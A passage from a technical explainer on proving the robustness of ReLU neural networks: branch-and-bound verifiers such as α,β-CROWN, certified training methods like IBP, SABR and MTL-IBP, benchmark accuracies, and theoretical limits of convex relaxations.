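a ≥ 0,  a ≥ z,  a ≤ u·d,  a ≤ z − l(1 − d)

With d = 1 these inequalities force a = z, and with d = 0 they force a = 0. If d can take any value between 0 and 1, they describe exactly the triangle. A MIP solver usually starts from this relaxed version, then fixes the switches at 0 or 1, one at a time. The exact verifier in Salman's experiments, which worked this way, finished within the hour on the networks trained with relaxation bounds but often ran out of time on the others.

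### Branch and bound

The solver's procedure is a form of branch and bound, which most leading verifiers now combine with fast linear bounds. The verifier computes a lower bound on the margin and stops if the bound is positive. Otherwise, it picks an unstable neuron, splits the problem into a part with z ≤ 0 and a part with z ≥ 0, and bounds each part. It discards parts with positive bounds and splits the rest again. The search ends when no parts remain or when the verifier finds an input with a negative margin.

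Splitting completes the proof for the example network:

| Part | Margin in this part | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ ≤ 0 | 2.5 − ReLU(z₂) | 0.5 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 | 2.5 − z₁ − ReLU(z₂) | −0.5 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0 | 2.5 − z₁ | 0.5 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 | 2.5 − z₁ − z₂ = 2.5 − 2x₁ | 0.5 |

The case z₁ ≤ 0 gives a lower bound of 0.5 without further splitting, because z₂ is at most 2. In the case z₁ ≥ 0, the triangle relaxation of z₂ still gives a negative bound, so the verifier splits z₂ as well. Both new parts give a bound of 0.5, the true minimum. Every input belongs to a part with a positive bound, which certifies the prediction.

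Fast bounds can be more useful here than tight ones. Xu and his co-authors replaced the LP in an existing verifier with α-CROWN, which can bound hundreds of branches at once on a GPU. On a wide CIFAR-10 network, the original verifier examined an average of 455 branches per property and timed out after an hour on 50% of properties. The new one examined over 53,000 branches, took about a ninth of the time, and timed out on 8.5%.

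After a split, ordinary CROWN can set ReLU(z₁) to zero in the part where z₁ ≤ 0, but it still minimises over the whole input box, including points where z₁ is positive. Suppose another network's margin in this part is 2 − 2x₁ − x₂. Its minimum over the whole box is −1, at (1, 1), but z₁ is 2 there, so that point lies outside the part.

β-CROWN, the method of Wang and his co-authors, puts the constraint into the formula with a multiplier β ≥ 0. Since z₁ is never positive in this part, adding βz₁ can only lower the expression, so the bound remains sound:

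margin ≥ 2 − 2x₁ − x₂ + β(x₁ + x₂)

With β = 1, the right-hand side is 2 − x₁, which is at least 1. The verifier tunes β and the slopes together by gradient ascent. On standard CIFAR-10 tests, it was up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with an LP solver.

Split constraints also matter for completeness. A part might require z₁ ≤ 0 for one neuron and z₁ − 1 ≥ 0 for another, which no input can satisfy. Xu and his co-authors proved that a verifier that ignores such conflicts can fail to resolve an empty part even after splitting every neuron. They used an LP solver to detect these cases. With multipliers, the conflict can be detected from the bound itself. Adding βz₁ and β(1 − z₁) raises the bound by β, so increasing β raises it without limit, which is possible only if the part is empty.

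The verifier α,β-CROWN, which took first place in the 2026 neural network verification competition, combines most of these techniques. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists optimised slopes, split constraints and cutting planes among the verifier's components, with MIP for smaller networks.

### Why the number of cases can double

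Each split turns one part into two, so n unstable neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ parts. Forty unstable neurons allow about a trillion parts, and image networks can have many more unstable neurons than that. The example needed three parts instead of four because one part didn't need a second split. Verifiers depend on stopping early in this way, so they try to split the neurons that will improve the bound most. For networks with only a few inputs, such as some aircraft controllers, verifiers can split the input ranges instead, but the number of parts then grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

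Katz and his co-authors proved in 2017 that verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether a set of allowed inputs contains one whose outputs satisfy given linear inequalities. It is in NP because, given the right on/off pattern of the ReLUs, an LP can quickly check the answer. It is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP, including 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r".

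A ReLU network can encode 3-SAT. Let each input lie between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false. For the clause above, let s = p + q + (1 − r). The clause's score, 1 − ReLU(1 − s), is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. To penalise inputs between 0 and 1, subtract p − ReLU(2p − 1) for each variable p, which is zero only when p is 0 or 1. The network adds up the clause scores and subtracts the penalties, so its output can equal the number of clauses only if some assignment satisfies all of them. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

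This applies to the worst case, and many real networks are much easier to verify. However, Kaulen and colleagues write in their 2026 study of certified training that hard properties often still cannot be verified within a reasonable computing budget.

### Discarding what is already proved

Clip-and-Verify, a 2025 addition to α,β-CROWN, reduces the number of parts by reusing bounds the verifier has already computed. Earlier versions of α,β-CROWN usually kept the hidden neurons' intervals from the start of the search because recomputing them for every part took too long. Zhou et al. report that, on one network, a full recomputation took 10 seconds per part, while re-evaluating the stored linear formulas on a smaller input box took 0.3 seconds.

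In the example, CROWN's bound was margin ≥ 0.5 − x₁, which is positive wherever x₁ is below 0.5, so only inputs with x₁ between 0.5 and 1 still need a proof. On this smaller box, z₁ and z₂ both lie in [−0.5, 2], so their upper lines become 0.8z + 0.4. The new bound is 1.7 − 1.6x₁, which is at least 0.1, so a single clipping step certifies the prediction without splitting any neuron.

Clip-and-Verify performs these steps throughout the search, and it can use split constraints in the same way. The variant that needs less computation only shrinks the box. The complete variant also uses the exact linear constraints to tighten the intervals of selected hidden neurons.

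On a benchmark of neural controllers, complete clipping cut the number of parts by 96%, from 142 million to 5.3 million, but the running time fell by only 27%, from 115 to 84 seconds, because each part took more work. On the nn4sys benchmark, complete clipping halved the number of parts but increased the running time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds, while the less computationally demanding variant reduced the time to under 1,200 seconds. On a CIFAR-100 benchmark of image classifiers, adding clipping to a verifier with cutting planes raised the number of proved properties from 121 to 131, out of at most 168 that could be true.

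## How are networks trained so that their robustness can be proved?

Certified training puts a verifier's bounds into the loss, which makes the network both more robust and easier to verify. Better verifiers help little when the network is too hard to verify. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) trained image classifiers on PGD attacks and then gave a branch-and-bound verifier 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier certified none of the first ten images on any of the networks.

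### Bounding the worst loss from below and from above

Adversarial training and certified training share an objective, which Mądry and his co-authors set out in 2017:

minimise, over the weights θ, the average of max_(x′ in B(x)) L(f_θ(x′), y)

The average runs over the training examples x, each with its correct class y. The inner maximum is the worst loss an attacker can cause on one example, and training adjusts the weights to keep it low. Computing this maximum exactly is as hard as exact verification, so both kinds of training use an approximation instead.

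Adversarial training minimizes the loss at the input that PGD finds. A better attack might find an input with higher loss, so this loss is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and training can reduce it while the worst-case loss stays high.

Certified training uses an upper bound. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, depends only on the leads m_j = f_y − f_j of the correct class over its rivals:

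L = log(1 + Σ_(j≠y) e^(−m_j))

This loss falls whenever a lead grows. Replacing each lead in the formula with a verifier's lower bound therefore gives an upper bound on the worst loss, called the verified loss.

Suppose PGD finds an input to a two-class classifier with a lead of 1.2, and the verifier's lower bound on the lead is −0.4. The adversarial loss is then 0.26 and the verified loss is 0.91, so the worst loss lies between them. If training brings the verified loss below log 2, about 0.69, the example is certified, because a lead of zero or less would make the loss at least log 2. The same threshold holds for any number of classes.

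### Why IBP training starts gently

Most certified training takes its bounds from IBP, which trains better networks than most tighter methods do. The calculation consists of matrix multiplications, absolute values and activation functions, so the training program can compute how the verified loss responds to each weight and adjust the weights as usual. Gowal and his co-authors combined the verified loss with the ordinary one:

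κ · L(clean) + (1 − κ) · L(verified)

During a ramp-up period, ε rises from 0 to its final value while κ falls from 1 to 0. Gowal's version needed hundreds of passes through the training data for this ramp-up.

Training raises ε slowly because intervals widen so much in an untrained network. In the earlier example with 400 inputs per layer, three layers widened an interval 1,000-fold. If training started at the full radius, the bounds on the leads would be so low that the loss would depend almost entirely on the width of the intervals rather than the content of the image. A network that ignores its input has intervals of zero width and, with ten classes, a verified loss of only log 10, about 2.3. Training could therefore reduce the loss quickly by shrinking weights and switching neurons off until the network was useless.

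When ε is zero, the box is a single point and the verified loss equals the clean loss, so the network can first learn to classify. Each small increase in ε then requires slightly narrower intervals from a network that already works. Kaulen and colleagues describe the schedule that most recent work uses, in which ε grows exponentially for the first quarter of the ramp-up and linearly after that.

The weight κ matters once ε has started to grow. If κ falls to zero too early, the network can again sacrifice accuracy for narrow intervals, and if κ stays near 1, training does little to narrow them. Later researchers dropped the gradual change in κ as unnecessary, but Kaulen and colleagues restored it and found it important for getting the best results from IBP, often with κ ending above zero.

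### CROWN-IBP and a better starting point

CROWN-IBP, from 2020, uses a tighter bound than IBP and takes less computation than CROWN. It bounds the hidden neurons with IBP and runs CROWN's backward pass only for the final margins. In the two-input example from the previous sections, IBP's intervals for the hidden neurons are already exact, so CROWN-IBP gives the same bound on the margin as CROWN, −0.5, while IBP alone gives −1.5.

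A second weight, β, shifts training from the CROWN-IBP bound to the plain IBP bound during the ramp-up. This gives the network tighter bounds early on, when IBP's bounds are loosest. The backward pass must cover every incorrect class, which is slow for a dataset with 200 classes. Loss fusion instead bounds the loss itself in one pass, which reduces the computation by a factor equal to the number of classes.

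Shi and colleagues addressed the same early problem in 2021 by changing the network's starting weights. They chose random weights with an average size of 2/n for a layer with n inputs, so that intervals on average keep the same width from layer to layer. With 400 inputs, the average size is 1/200, compared with 1/20 in the earlier example.

They also added a penalty that controls how many neurons are active, and a batch normalisation layer before every ReLU. Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's values using their average and spread over a batch of training images, and here it keeps the numbers of active and inactive neurons better balanced. These changes shortened the ramp-up and raised accuracy, and later IBP-based methods adopted them.

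### Mixing attacks with bounds

In Mao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, IBP training made a network very easy to verify but worse at classifying. At a radius of 2/255, or two grey levels per pixel, the IBP-trained network classified 67.5% of clean images correctly, compared with 88.7% for a network trained on PGD attacks. The verifier certified the IBP-trained network on 56.0% of the test images, and attacks failed on only 56.1%, so a stronger verifier could have certified very few more. Attacks on the PGD-trained network failed on 72.4% of the images.

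The verified loss has this effect because it penalises the network for outputs that no attack can produce. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) reports that better branch-and-bound verifiers encouraged researchers to relax this loss. If a strong verifier checks the network afterwards, training no longer has to produce a network that IBP alone can certify.

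SABR, published in 2023, applies IBP to a small part of the perturbation set. It runs PGD to find a damaging input, then propagates a box of radius τε around that point, where τ is between 0 and 1. If the point is too close to the edge of the perturbation set, SABR moves the centre inwards so the whole box fits. For a pixel of value 100 with ε equal to 8 grey levels and τ = 0.1, PGD might raise the value to 108. The small box would then be centred at 107.2 and run from 106.4 to 108. Setting τ = 1 gives ordinary IBP training, and as τ approaches zero, SABR becomes adversarial training.

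In the two-input network, the margin is 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1, and its true minimum is 0.5. Suppose PGD finds the worst case at (1, 0). With τ = 0.1, the small box has its centre at (0.9, 0) and a radius of 0.1. Both ReLU inputs then lie between 0.7 and 1.1, so the bound is 2.5 − 1.1 − 1.1 = 0.3, which is much closer to the true minimum than IBP's bound of −1.5.

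TAPS, also from 2023, divides the network instead of the perturbation set. IBP encloses the outputs of the first layers in a box, and PGD then searches that box for the values that produce the worst output from the remaining layers. IBP overestimates how bad the output can get and PGD may underestimate it, so their errors partly cancel. IBP's error grows exponentially with depth, so stopping IBP partway through the network removes much of that error. But TAPS can't correct a box that is already too large. In the two-input network, if the split came after the first layer, PGD could still choose the unreachable corner (2, 2), and the result would still be −1.5. A variant called STAPS starts from SABR's small box.

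MTL-IBP, from 2024, is the simplest of these methods. It computes both losses and takes a weighted average:

α · L(verified) + (1 − α) · L(adversarial)

Raising α from 0 to 1 moves the loss continuously from pure adversarial training to pure IBP training. "Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations" calls a loss with this property expressive, and argues that expressivity matters more than the exact way of mixing. SABR's loss is also expressive, with τ in the role of α.

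### Where the certificate comes from

SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP train with losses that are not guaranteed to be upper bounds on the worst-case loss. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so at τ = 0.1 SABR's small box fills 10⁻³⁰⁷² of the perturbation set's volume, and the training loss does not bound the loss in the rest of the set.

This fails in part of the two-input network's input space. If PGD starts at (−0.9, 0), both ReLUs are off and the gradient is zero, so the attack stays there. SABR's small box around that point gives a margin bound of 2.5, although the true minimum is 0.5. MTL-IBP fails in a similar way. If the margin is the lead over a single rival class, the worst-case loss is 0.47. The stuck attack gives a loss of 0.08 and IBP gives 1.70, so with α = 0.1 their weighted average is 0.24, about half the worst-case loss.

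A certificate's validity doesn't depend on how the network was trained. After training, a sound verifier uses the final weights to bound the margin over the whole perturbation set for each test image. A poor training loss can only reduce the number of test images that are certified.

The choice of verifier matters more for these networks, though. In the paper that introduced MTL-IBP, linear bounds alone certified the network on 51% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, and branch and bound certified it on 63%. For networks that Kaulen and colleagues trained with plain IBP, linear bounds certified 53% and attacks failed on only 57.5%, so a stronger verifier could add at most about 4.5 percentage points.

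### Accuracy in 2018 and in 2026

Ladner and colleagues report accuracies for six networks trained with MTL-IBP, which supplied one of the benchmarks in the 2026 verification competition. The networks are convolutional, with seven layers. For each network, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per image on 10,000 test images. The table sets three of the networks beside the results that Gowal and colleagues published in 2018. The last column gives Mao and colleagues' results for ordinary training on the seven-layer design. The 2026 network for TinyImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes, is a wider version of that design.

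| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | IBP, 2018: clean / certified | MTL-IBP, 2026: clean / certified | Ordinary training: clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | about 70% / 50% | 83.54% / 66.04% | 91.27% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | about 49% / 32% | 57.19% / 35.49% | 91.27% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | – | 41.89% / 28.35% | 47.96% |

Over eight years, certified accuracy at the smaller CIFAR-10 radius rose by about 16 percentage points and clean accuracy by about 13. At 8/255, certified accuracy rose by less than four points. The network certified at 8/255 misclassifies more than four in ten unperturbed images, and few applications could accept that error rate in exchange for a proof on about a third of images.

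Making a network wider can help or hurt. On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255, a wider network reached 85.37% clean accuracy but only 60.28% certified accuracy, partly because the verifier timed out on more images.

### How much of the progress came from better methods?

Papers on certified training usually compare a new method with the published scores of older ones. Those scores may come from a weaker verifier, a shorter training schedule or less careful tuning, so a new method can look better than it is.

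Mao and colleagues built CTBench to remove these differences. They put the methods into one code base, with the same architecture and verifier, and tuned each method systematically. They also corrected errors in how earlier programs handled batch normalisation. In some programs, the averages used for rescaling changed between the clean and robust parts of a single training step, so the two losses were effectively computed on different networks.

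Kaulen and colleagues objected to comparing methods by single scores. A developer can usually gain certified accuracy by giving up clean accuracy, so a method that does better at one setting may do worse at another. They instead compared Pareto fronts, the sets of trained networks that no other network beats on both measures. For each method and benchmark, they ran an automatic search three times, with 100 training runs each time. The search varied the learning rate, the length of the ramp-up, the training radius and the weights in the loss, among other settings. Fast verifiers scored the candidates during the search, and α,β-CROWN then checked those on the front.

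The table shows three values for certified accuracy: the one first published (for IBP, in the version by Shi and colleagues), the one measured in CTBench, and the highest one that Kaulen and colleagues list in their comparison with earlier work.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 52.9 → 56.0 → 56.0% | 35.0 → 35.3 → 35.4% | 17.9 → 19.8 → 21.6% |
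| CROWN-IBP | 54.0 → 57.1 → 60.9% | 33.4 → 32.6 → 34.4% | 17.9 → 22.1 → 22.2% |
| SABR | 62.8 → 63.6 → 64.4% | 35.1 → 35.3 → 35.0% | 20.5 → 21.0 → 28.9% |
| MTL-IBP | 63.2 → 64.4 → 64.5% | 35.4 → 35.4 → 35.3% | 26.1 → 27.7 → 30.7% |

At 8/255, the older methods now do about as well as the newer ones. The best scores for IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP differ by less than half a point, which is about as much as Kaulen and colleagues saw when they repeated the same training with different random seeds. MTL-IBP and SABR still have a few points more clean accuracy in some settings, but IBP and CROWN-IBP also appear on the combined front. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled.

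At the smaller radii, the newer methods are clearly better. On CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP trailed MTL-IBP by about nine points before tuning and by under four after it, but plain IBP is still more than eight points behind. On TinyImageNet, both older methods trail by at least as much. SABR tends to give the highest clean accuracy and MTL-IBP the highest certified accuracy.

The largest change in the table is SABR's gain of more than eight points on TinyImageNet, which came from tuning alone. One influential setting was the training radius, and some methods work better when it is larger than the test radius.

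Networks trained with different methods also tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues counted the MNIST test images that none of six certified networks could certify at a radius of 0.3. They found 452 out of 10,000, whereas independent mistakes would have produced essentially none. Some images seem to be hard for every current method, so combining several networks would not help much.

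All these scores are probably too high. Researchers in the field commonly tune their settings on the test images, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main comparison so that their results would be comparable. They then repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. Every front obtained this way was worse than the one tuned on the test set at 2/255, and nearly every one was worse at 8/255. Training on fewer images may explain part of the drop, but Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well these networks perform on new data.

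### Learning from a robust teacher

Two papers from 2026 use distillation to try to recover some of the accuracy that adversarial training achieves. In distillation, a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. In both papers, the teacher is an adversarially trained network with the same architecture as the student. It classifies well but is almost impossible to certify.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) trains the student to imitate the teacher's features, the activations that feed the last layer. Its method, CC-Dist, penalizes the squared distance between the teacher's features on the clean image and the student's features on altered versions of it. As with the loss, the worst distance over the perturbation set is too hard to compute, so CC-Dist mixes the distance at an attacked input with an upper bound from IBP. The rest of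 its loss comes from CC-IBP, which is closely related to MTL-IBP but averages the leads before computing the loss.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) uses the teacher's output probabilities instead. Its method, AD-CERT, keeps MTL-IBP's structure but replaces the adversarial loss with a measure of how far the student's probabilities on the attacked image are from the teacher's on the clean one. With an ordinary label, the adversarial loss keeps falling as the correct class's lead grows, so training always favors a larger lead. The teacher's probabilities set a finite target. If the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 and a rival 0.1, the student's ideal lead over that rival is log(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1.

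De Palma compared CC-Dist with CC-IBP over six repetitions:

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Clean accuracy, without → with teacher | Certified accuracy, without → with teacher |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.8 → 81.6% | 63.5 → 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.1 → 55.2% | 34.9 → 35.1% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.3 → 43.9% | 26.5 → 27.6% |
| ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, 1/255 | 26.4 → 28.6% | 13.6 → 14.1% |

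The gain in certified accuracy at 8/255 is no larger than the noise. At 2/255, the verifier certified 64.4% of the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images for a student and 1.2% for its teacher, so the student learned from the teacher's features without becoming as hard to verify.

AD-CERT reached certified accuracies of 65.1% and 35.8% on CIFAR-10 at the two radii and 28.2% on TinyImageNet, on average 0.37 points above the best earlier ReLU networks in Melis and colleagues' comparison. When they trained both distillation methods themselves with the same teacher, AD-CERT beat CC-Dist by 5.4 points of certified accuracy at 2/255. But they ran CC-Dist with the settings chosen for AD-CERT, and it certified 59.8% of images, well below the 64.6% that De Palma had obtained. They acknowledge that further tuning could narrow the gap. Most of the gap probably reflects uneven tuning, a problem CTBench was built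 to remove.

Careful tuning has so far produced results at least as good as distillation from a teacher network. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the MTL-IBP network from the 2026 competition has higher clean and certified accuracy than either distillation method. On TinyImageNet, Kaulen and colleagues' best MTL-IBP network has a certified accuracy about 2.5 points higher than AD-CERT's. A teacher might improve these networks too, but neither distillation paper tested this on networks tuned as thoroughly.

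At 8/255, neither tuning nor distillation has raised certified accuracy much above 35%. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limit at this radius. Melis and colleagues report that SortNet, a Lipschitz-bounded network with a different architecture, certifies 40.4% of the images at the same radius, with 54.8% clean accuracy.

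## Why do loose bounds often train better networks than tight ones?

Tighter bounds certify more images on a network that is already trained, but they usually don't make a better training loss. IBP gives the loosest bounds of any common relaxation, yet most of the best certified training methods rely on it. The leading explanation is that tighter relaxations produce a loss that is hard to minimise with gradient descent.

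### The paradox

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST using each of five relaxations in turn, at a radius of 0.3. They measured the tightness of each relaxation on an ordinarily trained network, by plotting the share of test images the relaxation could certify against the radius and taking the area under the curve. A larger area means tighter bounds.

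| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Zonotope | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The hBox relaxation handles affine layers exactly, like a zonotope, but encloses the output of each unstable ReLU in a plain interval. Here, CROWN-IBP keeps its tighter bound throughout training instead of shifting to IBP.

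On any network, hBox certifies every image that IBP certifies. The weights from IBP training would therefore score at least 86.8% with hBox, but training with hBox reached only 83.7%, so gradient descent failed to find better weights that existed.

The pattern held across four datasets. IBP came first in five of six combinations of dataset and network, and CROWN-IBP narrowly won the other.

### Jumps and traps in the loss

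Jovanović's team traced the problem to two properties of the bounds, discontinuity and sensitivity. A neuron that computes ReLU(x + w) + 1 shows how a discontinuity arises. Let x lie in [−1, 1], and let w be a parameter between −1 and 1 that training adjusts. The neuron's true minimum is 1. CROWN sets the slope of the line that bounds the ReLU from below by comparing the two ends of the ReLU's input interval, [w − 1, w + 1]. The slope is 0 when w is zero or less, which gives a lower bound of 1, and the slope is 1 when w is above zero, which gives a lower bound of w. The bound therefore drops from 1 to 0 as w rises past zero.

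Suppose we train to raise this bound, starting from w = 0.05. The gradient is +1, so training increases w, even though decreasing it slightly would make the bound jump from 0.05 to 1.

The hBox bounds jump when a neuron becomes stable. For example, ReLU(x + w) minus an identical copy of itself is always zero, but hBox bounds the two copies separately while w is below 1, so its lower bound approaches −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 the neuron becomes stable, the copies cancel, and the bound jumps to 0.

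IBP and zonotopes have no such jumps, but zonotopes and CROWN are highly sensitive, meaning that their bounds can depend on the weights in very complicated ways. If the first layer's weights move by an amount δ in a fixed direction, every IBP bound is a piecewise linear function of δ. Zonotopes and CROWN use the slope u/(u − l), whose numerator and denominator both depend on δ, and each later layer multiplies and adds such ratios. In a five-layer network with 100 neurons per layer, the output bound could, in the worst case, be a ratio of polynomials of degree 5.4 billion. Even a much simpler function of this type can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

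The most direct test of whether discontinuity harms training used loosened versions of IBP. One version widened every interval by 2 at each end before each ReLU. In the others, the padding jumped between values from 0 to 2, which made the bounds strictly tighter than with constant padding but discontinuous. Constant padding gave 73.4% certified accuracy on MNIST. Accuracy rose to 78.3% with one jump per unit of a neuron's input, but fell to 24.9% with 300 jumps and to 11.3% with 1,000, no better than giving every image the same label. The benefit of tighter bounds thus outweighed the harm from a few jumps, but many jumps ruined training.

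The evidence on sensitivity is weaker and comes mainly from zonotopes, which train badly even though they have no jumps. CROWN-IBP has jumps and is sensitive, yet it beat zonotopes in all six tests. The two properties therefore help explain why the alternatives to IBP train poorly, but they are less useful for explaining how those alternatives rank.

Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the relaxations. Keeping CROWN's lower slope at 1, for example, removes the jump at w = 0 but loosens the bounds and creates another jump where a neuron switches off. None of the modified relaxations beat IBP.

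### What IBP training does to a network

Training with IBP has its own drawback, because it works only if the network keeps its intervals tight. In their study of IBP training, Mao and colleagues measure this tightness as the ratio of the smallest possible output box to the IBP box, and call it propagation tightness. For example, it is 0.5 when the two-input network applies its first layer twice without a ReLU.

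The smallest possible box is too hard to compute for a ReLU network, so the ratio is calculated for an input box small enough that no ReLU switches. On a small MNIST network, this approximation was within 0.5% of the exact value up to the training radius.

Before training, tightness falls exponentially with depth and roughly as one over the square root of the width. It is about 0.056 for two linear layers with 500 neurons between them. Smaller starting weights, like those Shi and colleagues use, make the boxes narrower but don't change the tightness ratio.

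IBP training greatly increases tightness. The table compares methods on the same four-layer network for CIFAR-10. It includes two older methods: COLT, which uses no interval bounds, and IBP-R, which uses them only as a mild penalty. Their accuracies come from their original papers.

| Training method | Tightness, 2/255 | Clean / certified, 2/255 | Tightness, 8/255 | Clean / certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
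| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2% / – | 0.007 | 69.3% / – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% / 60.7% | 0.057 | 51.7% / 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% / 62.0% | 0.124 | 51.4% / 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% / 57.7% | 0.950 | 48.2% / 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% / 51.3% | 0.977 | 42.2% / 31.0% |

Clean accuracy falls at every step as tightness rises. At 2/255, the network with the highest certified accuracy has IBP boxes about 30 times too wide, so a strong verifier doesn't need tight intervals. At 8/255, the tightest networks have the highest certified accuracy. SABR is almost as tight as IBP at that radius, which may partly explain why the newer methods have gained so little there.

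The drop in accuracy comes from a restriction on the weights. In a two-layer linear network, each input reaches each output through every hidden neuron, and each path contributes the product of its two weights. IBP is exact for every input box only if, for any given input and output, no two of these products have opposite signs. The two-input example fails this condition because x₂ cancels in z₁ + z₂.

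If no weight is zero, the condition also means that the signs in one row and one column of the combined matrix determine all the other signs. With 10 inputs and 10 outputs, only 19 of the 100 signs can vary independently.

Adding depth makes this worse than adding width does. Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP on CIFAR-10 and found that certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers. Widening the networks kept raising it, though by less each time. On test images, widening raised certified accuracy in ten of eleven comparisons, by at most 1.2 points.

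### What IBP can certify in principle

*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proves that, in theory, there are accurate networks that IBP can certify. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region, and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose IBP bounds on every box in the region are within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on that box.

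This is possible because IBP's precision depends on how a network computes a function. Both of these formulas clip x to the range from 0 to 1:

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

For x in [0, 2], IBP gives [−1, 2] for the subtraction and exactly [0, 1] for the nested version. The proof cuts f into thin horizontal slices and builds each slice from small bumps on a grid. Nested clipping keeps the IBP error of each slice below the slice's height, and at most four slices contribute error on any box.

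The theorem provides no training method, and the network can be enormous. A grid over CIFAR-10 images with only two cells per input dimension would have 2³⁰⁷² cells.

A later result seems to contradict it. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, consider three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2. The network's output should be positive around the middle point and negative around the other two. At radius 1 the regions around neighbouring points touch, so certification is possible only at radii below 1. No ReLU network, whatever its size, allows IBP to certify all three points at every radius below 1.

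The proof uses the points where the regions touch, −1 and 1. The output changes sign at both, so it must be zero there. Mirman and his co-authors show that if a network gives the same output at two points, IBP's bounds include that output on some interval strictly between them. IBP therefore can't rule out zero on some interval inside (−1, 1), although the true output there is positive. For example, the network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) computes 1 − |x|. Its true minimum on [−r, r] is 1 − r, but IBP's lower bound is 1 − 2r, so IBP certifies the middle point only for radii below 0.5.

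The two theorems are compatible because the universal approximation theorem allows an error of δ. At a radius of 0.99, the true minimum of 1 − |x| is 0.01, so a network with δ = 0.005 has a positive IBP bound. As the radius approaches 1, the minimum approaches zero, so δ must shrink too. For each radius below 1, some network has a positive bound, but no single network has one for all these radii.

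Mirman and colleagues present their theorem as an explanation for the low accuracy of certified networks. That seems too strong, because benchmarks require certificates at only one fixed radius. Their result for networks with a single hidden layer does apply at a fixed radius. IBP cannot certify such a network at a radius of 0.5 on nine or more points that lie 2 apart on a line and alternate in class, however many neurons the network has. If IBP certification is not required, a network with one hidden layer can robustly classify any number of these points.

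### What tighter relaxations can certify

In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) studied which piecewise linear functions can be computed by a network whose bounds under a given relaxation are exact on every box. For functions of one input, such a network exists for IBP if the function is monotonic, which excludes |x|. CROWN and the triangle relaxation also allow all convex functions, including |x|, and relaxations that treat several neurons jointly allow every piecewise linear function. For these convex functions, the triangle relaxation is exact on exponentially more networks than CROWN with a fixed lower slope, so training would have more good solutions available.

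With two inputs, the triangle relaxation gives loose bounds even for max(x, y), which a network can compute as y + ReLU(x − y). On the unit square, the triangle's upper bound is y + (x − y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at (1, 1), although the true maximum is 1. The team proved that no finite ReLU network for max(x, y) avoids this problem.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that even the tightest joint relaxation of each whole layer can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount. However, adding ReLU neurons that don't change the network's function can make this relaxation's bounds exact, which is impossible in general for single-neuron relaxations. Tight bounds could therefore support better networks than IBP does, if training could find those networks.

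### Smoothing the loss

Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tried to make the loss easier to minimise. They replace the loss at the current weights θ with its average over nearby weights:

L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + η), where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

Unlike randomized smoothing, this method adds noise to the weights, and only during training, so the final network is an ordinary one with deterministic certificates. Averaging the loss over the noise removes its jumps and makes its local minima less sharp. In the one-neuron example with σ = 0.1, gradient descent at w = 0.05 now correctly decreases w.

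Nobody can compute the average exactly, so the team tested two approximations. PGPE (policy gradients with parameter-based exploration) needs only loss values. It compares the loss after adding a random change to the original weights with the loss after subtracting the same change from them. With 256 weight samples per step, PGPE was practical only for small networks. The table shows certified accuracy for a three-layer network.

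| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | IBP, ordinary gradient | CROWN, ordinary gradient | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
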